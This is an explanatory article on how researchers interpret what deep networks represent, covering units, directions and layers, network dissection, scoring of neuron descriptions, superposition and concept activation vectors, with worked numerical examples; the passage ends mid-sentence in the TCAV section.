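# Explaining what deep networks represent: units, vectors and layers, and their part in transfer learning

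## What are units, vectors and layers, and what does it mean to explain them?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple numerical steps. Millions of numbers govern those steps, and a training procedure adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are good enough. Because nobody chooses these numbers by hand, an engineer can list every operation that a trained network performs and still not know what the intermediate results stand for. Researchers call these results activations, and the activations at a given point in the network are its representation of the input at that point.

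To explain a network's behaviour, or to build a new system from an old one with less effort, people need to know what information the network's representations hold. A feature is a property of the input that the network's activations encode. Features learned for one task are sometimes useful for another, and reusing them is called transfer learning.

### Processing and representation

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, separated two things that an explanation of a deep network might be about. An explanation of its processing answers why this particular input led to that particular output. They liken it to the execution trace of a computer program, the step-by-step record of one run. An explanation of its representation answers what information the network contains, and they liken that to an account of the program's internal data structures. (Their survey has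 a further category for networks that engineers design to explain themselves.)

Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra". To explain the processing, a researcher can cover one portion of the photograph after another and record how much the output changes, which gives a map of the portions that mattered. The researcher can also fit a simple linear model that imitates the network on slightly altered copies of the photograph. Both methods explain the output for a single input. An explanation of the representation, such as "this layer carries information about stripes", applies to photographs in general. That claim can be true even when the label "zebra" depends mostly on the savannah in the background.

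Studying a network's representations is more practical than studying its individual operations. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations on a single image, far too many for anyone to go through. But those operations are organized into about 100 layers, and each layer computes between 64 and 2048 numbers for each position in the image. Gilpin and colleagues describe these as bottlenecks through which the data flows.

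Any such explanation is a compromise between completeness and ease of understanding. A printout of every parameter and operation would be a complete account of the network, but a human reader would learn nothing from it. A one-word label for some part of the network is easy to understand but leaves out most of the behaviour. Much of the disagreement over whether to study single units, combinations of units or whole layers is about how much completeness to give up for a description that people can understand.

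### One layer at three scales

Gilpin and colleagues divide explanations of representation by granularity, into explanations of layers, units and vectors. For any one input, a layer with n units produces a list of n numbers, a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), which is a point in n-dimensional space.

- A unit is one coordinate axis of that space. To study unit 5 is to look at a₅ and ignore the rest.
- A direction, or representation vector, is a weighted sum of units. It has a list of weights w, and its reading for an input is the single number w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.
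- The layer is the whole space, with all n numbers taken together.

Every unit is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Many directions combine several units instead, and a layer with only two units is enough to show why this matters.

| Animal | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum of the units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra (striped) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tiger (striped) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
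| Horse (plain) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lion (plain) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The tiger and the horse both score 1 on unit 1, so no threshold on that unit can separate them. The zebra and the horse both score 1 on unit 2, so no threshold there can separate them either. A researcher who inspects the units one at a time would correctly conclude that neither detects stripes, but might also wrongly conclude that the layer has no information about stripes. The direction with weights (1, 1) gives each striped animal a score of 4 and each plain one a score of 2, so a threshold at 3 separates the two groups.

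The sum also loses information. Zebra and tiger both score 4, so the sum can't distinguish them, although the layer's full activations can. Some properties can't be read from any direction using a single threshold. One example is whether the animal is a cat, which groups the tiger with the lion and the zebra with the horse. One third of the zebra's activations plus two thirds of the horse's equals (5/3, 1), and so does one third of the tiger's plus two thirds of the lion's. Any weighted sum of the units must therefore give the two mixtures the same score, which would be impossible if a threshold separated the cats from the other animals. Two thresholds on unit 2 do separate them, because its activation is between 0.5 and 2 for the zebra and the horse and outside that range for the cats. What a layer "contains" therefore depends partly on how complex a rule one is willing to use to read it.

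The division into three scales is still in use, though not always in this form. In *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2026) keep layers and units but replace vectors with "blocks", which are groups of units. Blocks and vectors differ substantially. A block made of both units in the table is the entire layer, whereas the stripe direction is one particular weighting of them, and most other weightings would not separate the striped animals from the plain ones. Xiao and colleagues also classify covering up parts of an image under blocks, whereas Gilpin and colleagues treat it as a way of explaining processing.

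### How a convolutional network is built

A convolutional network runs the same small feature detectors at every position of an image. Each detector uses a set of weights to compute one number from a small patch of the previous layer's output. A nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero, then turns that number into an activation. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on visualizing what such networks detect, pictures a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel, or which detector produced the activation. Each cell is one neuron, meaning one detector at one position.

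The cube can be divided in several ways, and each has a drawback. Summarizing a channel in one number shows how strongly the network detected, for example, floppy ears over the whole image, but not where they were. A slice through all the channels at one position shows the place but combines everything detected there. Single neurons show both what was detected and where, but a layer of GoogLeNet, the image classifier used as the article's example, has tens of thousands of them. The article therefore also uses an algorithm to find groups, which are combinations of positions and channels that tend to be active together. There are few enough groups for a person to take in, but the algorithm has to compute a new set for every image. In studies of convolutional networks, "unit" usually means a channel, so a layer with 512 channels counts as having 512 units.

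The word "hierarchy" causes confusion because it can describe two different things in a network like GoogLeNet. One is a hierarchy of containment, in which units sit inside layers and layers sit inside the network. The other is a hierarchy of abstraction, in which features change with depth. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows edges in early layers, and more complex shapes and parts of objects in later ones. Moving from studying units to studying layers therefore does not mean moving from simple features to abstract ones. A single unit late in the network may respond to a dog's snout, while an entire early layer responds to edges and patches of colour.

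### How a transformer is built

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Much later work on language models relies on the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The network first assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so that x becomes x + F(x). This running sum is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and feedforward layers so far. At the end of the stack, a final matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

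Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's stream by a matrix to get a "value" vector, then averages the value vectors of the tokens it attends to, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. It multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's stream. A head in a large model typically handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream may have thousands.

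The feedforward layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times the width of the stream, and applies a nonlinear function to each number. The results are the feedforward activations, which people call the neurons of a transformer. A second matrix then shrinks the list back to the width of the stream, which gives the feedforward output. A study of "layer 12" of a language model may therefore concern the attention output, the feedforward activations, the feedforward output or the residual stream, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

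The difference matters most for single units. The nonlinear function acts on each feedforward neuron separately, so the axes of that space have a special role in the computation. The residual stream has no such axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. (They leave out normalisation steps, on the ground that these largely merge into the neighbouring weights.) If the two units in the table of animals were coordinates of a residual stream, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would make one new coordinate equal to the old sum divided by the square root of two, which is about 2.83 for the zebra and the tiger and about 1.41 for the horse and the lion. The rotated network would have a stripe unit, which the original lacks, but would give the same output for every input. A single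 coordinate of a residual stream therefore need not mean anything, and it makes more sense to search for directions than for units. Whether single feedforward neurons have a meaning is an open question, since a special role in the computation does not guarantee a meaning that people can name.

The stream also receives output from many more feedforward neurons than it has dimensions, about 100 times as many by the halfway point of a 50-layer transformer. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret.

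This picture does not fit every transformer exactly. The original transformer normalised the stream after every addition, whereas modern language models normalise the input to each module and so keep an unbroken additive path through the network, as *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) explains. Most language models still carry a single stream, according to *xHC* (2026), but some recent ones do not. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a family of models with several parallel residual streams. Each module reads a weighted mix of the streams and adds its output back to them with another set of weights, while a square matrix blends the streams with one another. The feedforward layers in these models are also mixtures of experts, which hold many small feedforward networks and send each token through only a few of them. Most feedforward neurons therefore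 have no activation for a given token.

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the smaller model of that family, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams of 4096 dimensions each. A typical module used about two of the four, though which stream dominated changed with depth. The streams differed from one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.40 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). Most of the blending between streams happened in the first half of the network. Switching it off there raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 41%, compared with 1.9% in the second half. In the later layers, then, the model comes close to having four separate running sums.

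It is not yet clear how well existing methods work on models with more than one residual stream. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at a time, and then restored one of the pair. With streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the change in the model's predictions on average, while restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, although the streams had looked fairly similar by a standard measure. A researcher who studied only one stream could easily miss where the model was using the information. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) deals with another variant, in which each module takes a learned mixture of earlier outputs instead of their sum. Most of what researchers have established about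 directions in language models comes from models with one stream, and it may need checking again in these newer designs.

### Transfer learning, and reuse as a form of explanation

The vocabulary of transfer learning in this field follows *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014). An engineer first trains a base network on a base task, which usually has a lot of data. The engineer then copies the first n layers into a target network, gives the remaining layers random weights, and trains the target network on the target task. During this training, the engineer can either freeze the copied layers, which keeps their weights fixed while the new layers learn, or fine-tune them, which updates their weights along with the rest.

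The choice between freezing and fine-tuning the copied layers depends on the amount of target data and the number of copied parameters. With few examples and many parameters, fine-tuning risks overfitting, where the network adapts to chance features of those examples and does worse on new ones. Engineers often freeze the copied layers in this case. With plenty of data or few parameters, fine-tuning can improve the result.

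Reuse works to the extent that the features are general, meaning suitable for both tasks, and fails to the extent that they are specific to the base task. The first layer of an image classifier is general. It almost always learns to detect edges at various angles (with Gabor filters) and blobs of colour, whatever the images and training objective. The last layer is specific because it has one output unit for each class in the base task. Yosinski and colleagues, who measured how generality changes from layer to layer, define the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which they can be used for task B. Generality therefore depends on both tasks, so a layer that is general with respect to bird photographs may be quite specific with respect to X-rays.

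Gilpin and colleagues also treat reuse on a new task as a way to explain a layer, and it is the main way in their survey, because claims about what a layer represents are hard to check directly. A researcher who explains a network's processing, for example with a simplified model, can compare that model's outputs with the network's. There is no such output to compare with a claim that a layer carries information about bird species, but the researcher can train a simple classifier on the layer's activations and see whether it can tell the species apart. If it can, the layer contained the information in a form that needed little further processing. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful one might have worked out the species from much less processed data.

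Their example is an experiment by Razavian, who took the output of an internal layer of a network trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Simple classifiers using that output could distinguish bird species, recognise scenes, detect attributes and locate objects, and they beat the best systems of the time without anyone training a new deep network. The result was useful for engineering, and it also showed that the layer held much more information than the network needed to predict object labels.

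The same reasoning applies to units and vectors. Network dissection scores single units on how well they locate labelled visual concepts. Concept activation vectors are directions fitted to a concept that a person has chosen. On this view, both methods are tests on a substitute task. In the table of animals, the substitute task was to tell striped animals from plain ones, which the sum of the units could do but no single unit could.

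This kind of test covers only the tasks researchers try, and a layer that fails on one task may hold a lot of information useful for another. The more serious weakness is that success shows only what a classifier can extract from a layer, which the network's own later layers may not use. Gilpin and colleagues therefore suggest also testing explanations on networks whose behavior the researcher already knows. The researcher trains several versions of a network on images with a class name printed across them, varying how often the name is correct from version to version. Some versions come to depend on the text and others on the picture, and a faithful explanation of the representation should distinguish them.

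## How do researchers find out what a single unit responds to?

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that give the unit its highest activations, and look for what they have in common. A researcher can also build an input from scratch that activates the unit strongly. With both methods, a person has to look at the examples and judge what the unit responds to, and much of the later work is an attempt to replace that judgment with a score.

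### Collecting examples and optimising them

Collected examples have the advantage of being real inputs, and a researcher can look at those that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it most. Their main weakness is that things occur together in real images. If a unit's top images all show dogs on lawns, the unit may respond to the dog, the grass or the combination. The top images also leave out any pictures of dogs on lawns that don't activate the unit.

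Optimisation can help distinguish the features that activate a unit from those that merely tend to appear alongside them. The online article *Feature Visualization* (2017) demonstrates the method on GoogLeNet. The process starts with an image of random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to increase that activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, this mostly produces noisy, high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift, rotate and scale the image slightly between steps. Some restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. This gives the most realistic pictures, but a viewer can't easily tell which parts reflect the unit and which reflect the generative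 network.

An optimised image also tends to show only one of the things that activate a unit. For one GoogLeNet channel, the method produced something like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers optimised several images at once and favoured differences between them, some had no eyes, but all shared the texture of fur. Real photographs supported the broader reading that the channel responds to fur texture. One that activated it showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Another channel responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, which no single label sensibly covers.

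Naming a unit can leave out detail about what it responds to, even when the label is obvious. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ears and in what surrounds them. The article therefore represents each unit with an optimised picture instead of a word. Pictures keep more of the detail, but researchers can't count them or use them to compare networks.

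### Network dissection, step by step

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measures what each unit responds to. It treats the unit as a detector of where a concept appears in an image and scores how well it detects that concept.

1. They merged five image collections into one dataset, Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though texture and scene labels cover whole images. One pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".
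2. They run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position. The unit's threshold is the value that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
3. The unit's map of activations is coarser than the image, so they enlarge it to the size of the image by interpolation. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask.
4. For each concept, they count the pixels that are in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. They add up the pixels over all the relevant images before dividing.
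5. A unit counts as a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and it takes the label of its best-scoring concept. The score for a layer is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, the mask for "lamp" covers 1,000, and they share 200. Together they cover 400 + 1,000 − 200 = 1,200 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,200, or about 0.17. This is well above the cut-off, even though only half of the unit's mask is on lamps and it covers only a fifth of the lamp pixels.

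The cut-off is lenient. With masks of these sizes, 54 shared pixels would meet it, even though only about one in seven of the unit's pixels would then be on a lamp. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed how many units counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked. Low scores are also to be expected, because every unit's mask covers roughly 0.5% of the total area. A concept that covers 5% of that area therefore can't score much above 0.1, however well the unit tracks it.

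To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 top-activating images per unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They had trained the network, AlexNet, to recognise scenes. AlexNet is an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5). For conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. For conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few suitable words for low-level patterns. A unit that responds consistently to something outside Broden's vocabulary gets a poor score, so a low score does not show that a unit is meaningless.

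*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the method that uses a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects) instead of human labels and raises the share of positions above the threshold to 1%. It also shows that a unit with a low IoU can still distinguish one kind of object from others. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on scenes, matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. But a simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The network's training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane".

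### Which concepts appear in which networks

In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the early layers mostly detect colours and textures, and the later ones mostly detect objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, reports the numbers for each layer, based on descriptions written by people. Raters found 57 of the 96 units in conv1 interpretable: 36 responded to colours, 19 to textures and 2 to objects. In conv5, they found 194 of 256 interpretable, including 114 for objects, 21 for scenes and only 12 for colours.

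VGG-16 followed a similar pattern in the 2020 study. Its units detected the most object classes, 51, in the last convolutional layer, and the most object parts two layers earlier. Bau and colleagues found a different pattern in a generator that turns random numbers into pictures of kitchens. Units that matched objects and parts were most common in the middle of its 15 convolutional layers, before the network had filled in the pixels.

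The training task also affects what units detect. AlexNet developed more detectors when trained on scenes than on ImageNet's object labels. A scene contains many objects, so a network that has to recognise kitchens probably benefits from detecting ovens. Training without human labels, for instance by reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, produced many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, as might be expected, since its inputs had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent the concepts that a network's task requires.

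Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret because the layers being compared have different numbers of units. Zhou and colleagues rank ResNet first by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But VGG comes first when they divide this count by the number of units. Tripling the width of AlexNet's conv5 to 768 units produced many more detectors, with accuracy about half a percentage point lower. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

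Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The number of detectors is therefore a poor guide to how well a network performs its task.

### The rotation experiment

All of this assumes that single units are worth labelling. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's space are interpretable, and units look interpretable only because most directions would. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual, and training tends to line them up with individual units.

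Under the two hypotheses, rotating the axes should have different effects. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of conv5 in scene-trained AlexNet and applied a random rotation Q to their activations, so that each new "unit" was a weighted sum of the old ones. Let f(x) be the original representation of an image x and g the rest of the network, so the original output is g(f(x)). The rotated representation is r = Qf(x). A modified network that first undoes the rotation, g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), gives the same output for every image, because Qᵀ reverses Q. The rotation therefore loses no information. Under the first hypothesis, the number of concepts detected should stay about the same, even if the particular concepts differ.

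The number fell by 80% after the full rotation. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the size of the rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. To test whether a network can learn from rotated activations without being given the reverse rotation, they froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the layers after them. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

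The result is good evidence against the first hypothesis, at least for these networks and for the concepts in Broden. The units of a convolutional layer match nameable concepts much more often than random directions do. A plausible reason is that the nonlinear function gives a layer's units a special role. The coordinates of a residual stream lack that role, so the result should not carry over to them.

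The result is weaker than it may first appear, because some detectors remained after the rotation, and *Feature Visualization* describes random directions as often interpretable, though less often than units. The experiment also does not show that units are the best directions available, since a random direction mixes all 256 units with arbitrary weights and is very different from a direction fitted to a concept.

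The experiment may also explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who compared units and random directions by looking at their top images, reached the opposite conclusion. A few top images can make a direction look much more selective than it is. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction's IoU for heads over the full dataset was low.

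### Written descriptions of language-model neurons

Broden has no real counterpart for text, where a neuron might respond to a topic, a grammatical construction or a single piece of punctuation. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write the descriptions instead. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) summarises their procedure in three steps. First, GPT-4 reads passages together with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation. Then GPT-4, given only that explanation, predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. Finally, the explanation is scored by the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. Researchers have since adapted this simulation scoring to images. *LINE* (2026), a method for describing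 vision neurons, uses an image-and-text model to predict activations from a description.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all evaluations of neuron explanations use a formula to compare two lists of numbers. One list records how active the neuron is on each input, and the other records whether the described concept is present. Evaluations differ in the formula, in who or what supplies the concept labels, in whether they label whole inputs or single tokens and pixels, and in which inputs they use.

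In one example, a neuron activates only on pets, and the test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit a description of the neuron. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
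| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. IoU gives a perfect score only to the correct description. (In the lamp example, recall was 0.5 and precision 0.2.)

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks for the formulas. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of a correct concept's positive labels. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many. A reliable formula's score should fall in both tests, and a formula passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons, both real and idealised. Of 18 formulas, five passed clearly: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

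Many popular scores failed one or both tests. Recall never fell in the extra labels test, and AUC, which measures how well a score ranks positives above negatives, fell for only 59% of real neurons. Accuracy and Spearman rank correlation failed both tests. Mean activation difference, which compares a neuron's average activation with and without the concept, failed the missing labels test. These scores failed mainly because most neurons are rarely active. If a concept occurs in one in a thousand inputs, doubling its labels at random lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%.

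These results cast doubt on some common practices. Asking people whether a description fits a unit's top images, as raters did to check network dissection's labels, measures only recall or something close to it. Network dissection's overlap score passes both tests. Pearson correlation passes when the inputs are a uniform random sample, but Bills and colleagues used a mixture of top-activating and random passages. With that kind of mixture, correlation fell for only 60% of real neurons in the extra labels test, compared with nearly 100% under uniform sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a score is good.

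### How well the descriptions predict activations

The original GPT-4 descriptions seem to predict neurons' activations poorly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 neurons that Bills and colleagues had described in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations, which accounts for less than 3% of the variance.

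A rule that ignored the descriptions scored higher, at 0.227. The published data list each neuron's five top-activating passages first, and the rule predicted activity throughout those five and nowhere else. A score of about 0.2 on this benchmark can therefore come from knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them do. The result doesn't mean that GPT-4 exploited the order of the passages, because GPT-4 never saw that order and Chen devised the rule after examining the data.

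The descriptions still contain some real information. When Jev, a newer commercial model, made predictions from the same descriptions, the average was 0.197. It dropped to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among neurons.

Part of the difficulty is that one sentence often can't cover everything a neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to split a neuron's activating texts into groups, describe each group separately, and revise the descriptions over several rounds based on their scores. Neurons had an average of about five groups in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Average correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the model and layer, and revision accounted for 0.05 to 0.10 of that. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 0.16, because the networks are different and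 each description has to account for only one group of texts that strongly activate the neuron, which is easier than predicting its activity on text in general.

Another approach starts from the neuron's weights. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) multiply a neuron's weights by the model's final matrix to measure how strongly they align with each token in the vocabulary. They then search for directions close to the neuron's own that align strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. Before each new search, they hide the tokens they have already found. A language model describes each direction from its top tokens and some activating texts, and these descriptions together form the account of the neuron. In head-to-head comparisons, these accounts won two to three times as often as descriptions from strong activation-based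 methods.

A description can win such a comparison without being accurate. Avrahamy and colleagues also had a language model write texts that matched the description of a single direction and texts that did not, and tested whether the matching texts activated the neuron more. Between 46% and 71% of their descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for the alternatives they tested. Many descriptions therefore still lacked support. The test also resembles mean activation difference, which overrates narrow descriptions, but their method also did better on a separate test of how much of the neuron's activity the descriptions covered.

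Scores for individual descriptions may also be unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are directions that a small added network learns from a layer's activations. Researchers describe and score these in much the same way as neurons. Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation score, but drawing a different random sample of activating examples changed the scores so much that differences between latents did not persist at all. The ten best-described latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were much steadier, so an average over hundreds of units may be usable. But a list of a network's "most interpretable" units from a single run may depend heavily on which examples were drawn.

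## When is a concept carried by a direction instead of a single unit?

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One example is the GoogLeNet channel from the last section, which responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, describes how one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, code snippets and proper names.

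We would expect directions, not single units, to carry concepts in a transformer's residual stream, because its coordinates have no special role. In layers whose units do have a special role, the leading explanation for concepts carried by directions is superposition, in which a network stores more features than the layer has units by using overlapping directions. Each feature still has its own direction, but each unit contributes to many features. The rotation experiment tested only random directions, so it isn't evidence against superposition.

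### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network must represent three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The next layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two units' activations, with the feature's direction as the weights. A rectifier then replaces any negative result with zero.

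| Active at strength 1 | Activations | Readouts of A, B, C | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

An active feature lowers the readouts of the other two by half its strength, an effect called interference. When only one feature is active, the rectifier removes the interference. When two are active at strength 1, it can't, and each has a readout of only 0.5. A weak feature can disappear. If A has strength 1 and B has strength 0.4, the readout of B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which the rectifier turns into zero. When all three are active at equal strength, the activations are the same as if nothing were active.

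Neither unit corresponds to a single feature. Unit 1 goes up with A and down with both B and C, and unit 2 goes up with B and down with C. Labelling the units would give two confusing descriptions of a layer that has three simple features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to represent red, green and blue. A dark red (red 1/3, green 0, blue 0) has the same activations as a salmon (red 1, green 2/3, blue 2/3), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel out. If at most two of the colours are present at a time, every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture, so the activations determine both strengths, even though the simple readout in the table gets them wrong.

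Whether a network gains from this arrangement depends on how often its features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The network could instead give A and B a unit each and drop C, always guessing C's average value, p, for an average squared error of p(1 − p). With the three overlapping directions, the squared error is 0 when at most one feature is active, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are. The average is 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³, or 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

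The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. If each feature is active half the time, overlapping directions are worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, overlapping directions are about 65 times better. Sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input, therefore makes superposition worthwhile.

### Superposition in trained networks and larger layers

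Small networks learn such arrangements in training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to compress a list of features x into fewer units and then rebuild it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here ReLU is the rectifier, each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. A negative offset lets the ReLU remove small positive interference as well. In the synthetic training data, each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others.

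With 20 features and 5 units, a network without the rectifier always stored only the five most important features. A network with the rectifier did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues regard this as proof that superposition can occur in neural networks, but they say it is very unclear which of the results generalise to real networks.

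Larger layers have room for many more features with much less interference. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between directions of length 1, where overlap is the size of the false readout that one feature causes in another. Among any n such directions in a layer of d units, at least one pair must have an overlap of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) or more. For three directions and two units, the limit is 0.5, as in the table. For 10,000 directions and 1,000 units, it is only 0.03, though an arrangement that reaches the limit does not exist for every n and d.

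Small errors can still add up when many features are active. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that suitable directions and offsets let a rectifier identify every active feature. With evenly spaced directions, this works for any combination of up to roughly √d active features. If the combination is random, it almost always works for many more, on the order of d/log n. The proofs show what a layer could hold, but they don't establish whether training finds directions this good.

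### Finding the direction of a chosen concept

If a concept has a direction, a researcher can use labelled examples to look for that direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) do this with concept activation vectors, then measure how much a network's output responds to them. This lets them test, for example, whether stripes matter to the label "zebra".

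1. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures for comparison. Thirty pictures of a concept were enough in some of their experiments.
2. They run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer. In a convolutional network, this means every channel at every position, joined into one long list.
3. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in the layer's space. The vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped examples and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
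4. For each photograph of a zebra, they calculate how fast the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved a tiny step along v. If h is the function that turns the layer's activations a into the score, this directional derivative is S = ∇h(a) · v.
5. The final result, called the TCAV score, is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

In the table of animals in the first section, the direction with weights (1, 1) separated the striped animals from the plain ones. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the zebra score for one photograph rises by 2 when the activation of unit 1 increases by 1, and falls by 1 when the activation of unit 2 increases by 1. Then S = 2 × 0.71 − 1 × 0.71 = 0.71, so S is positive for this photograph. If S is positive for 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of S, so 90 tiny positive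 values count as much as 90 large ones.

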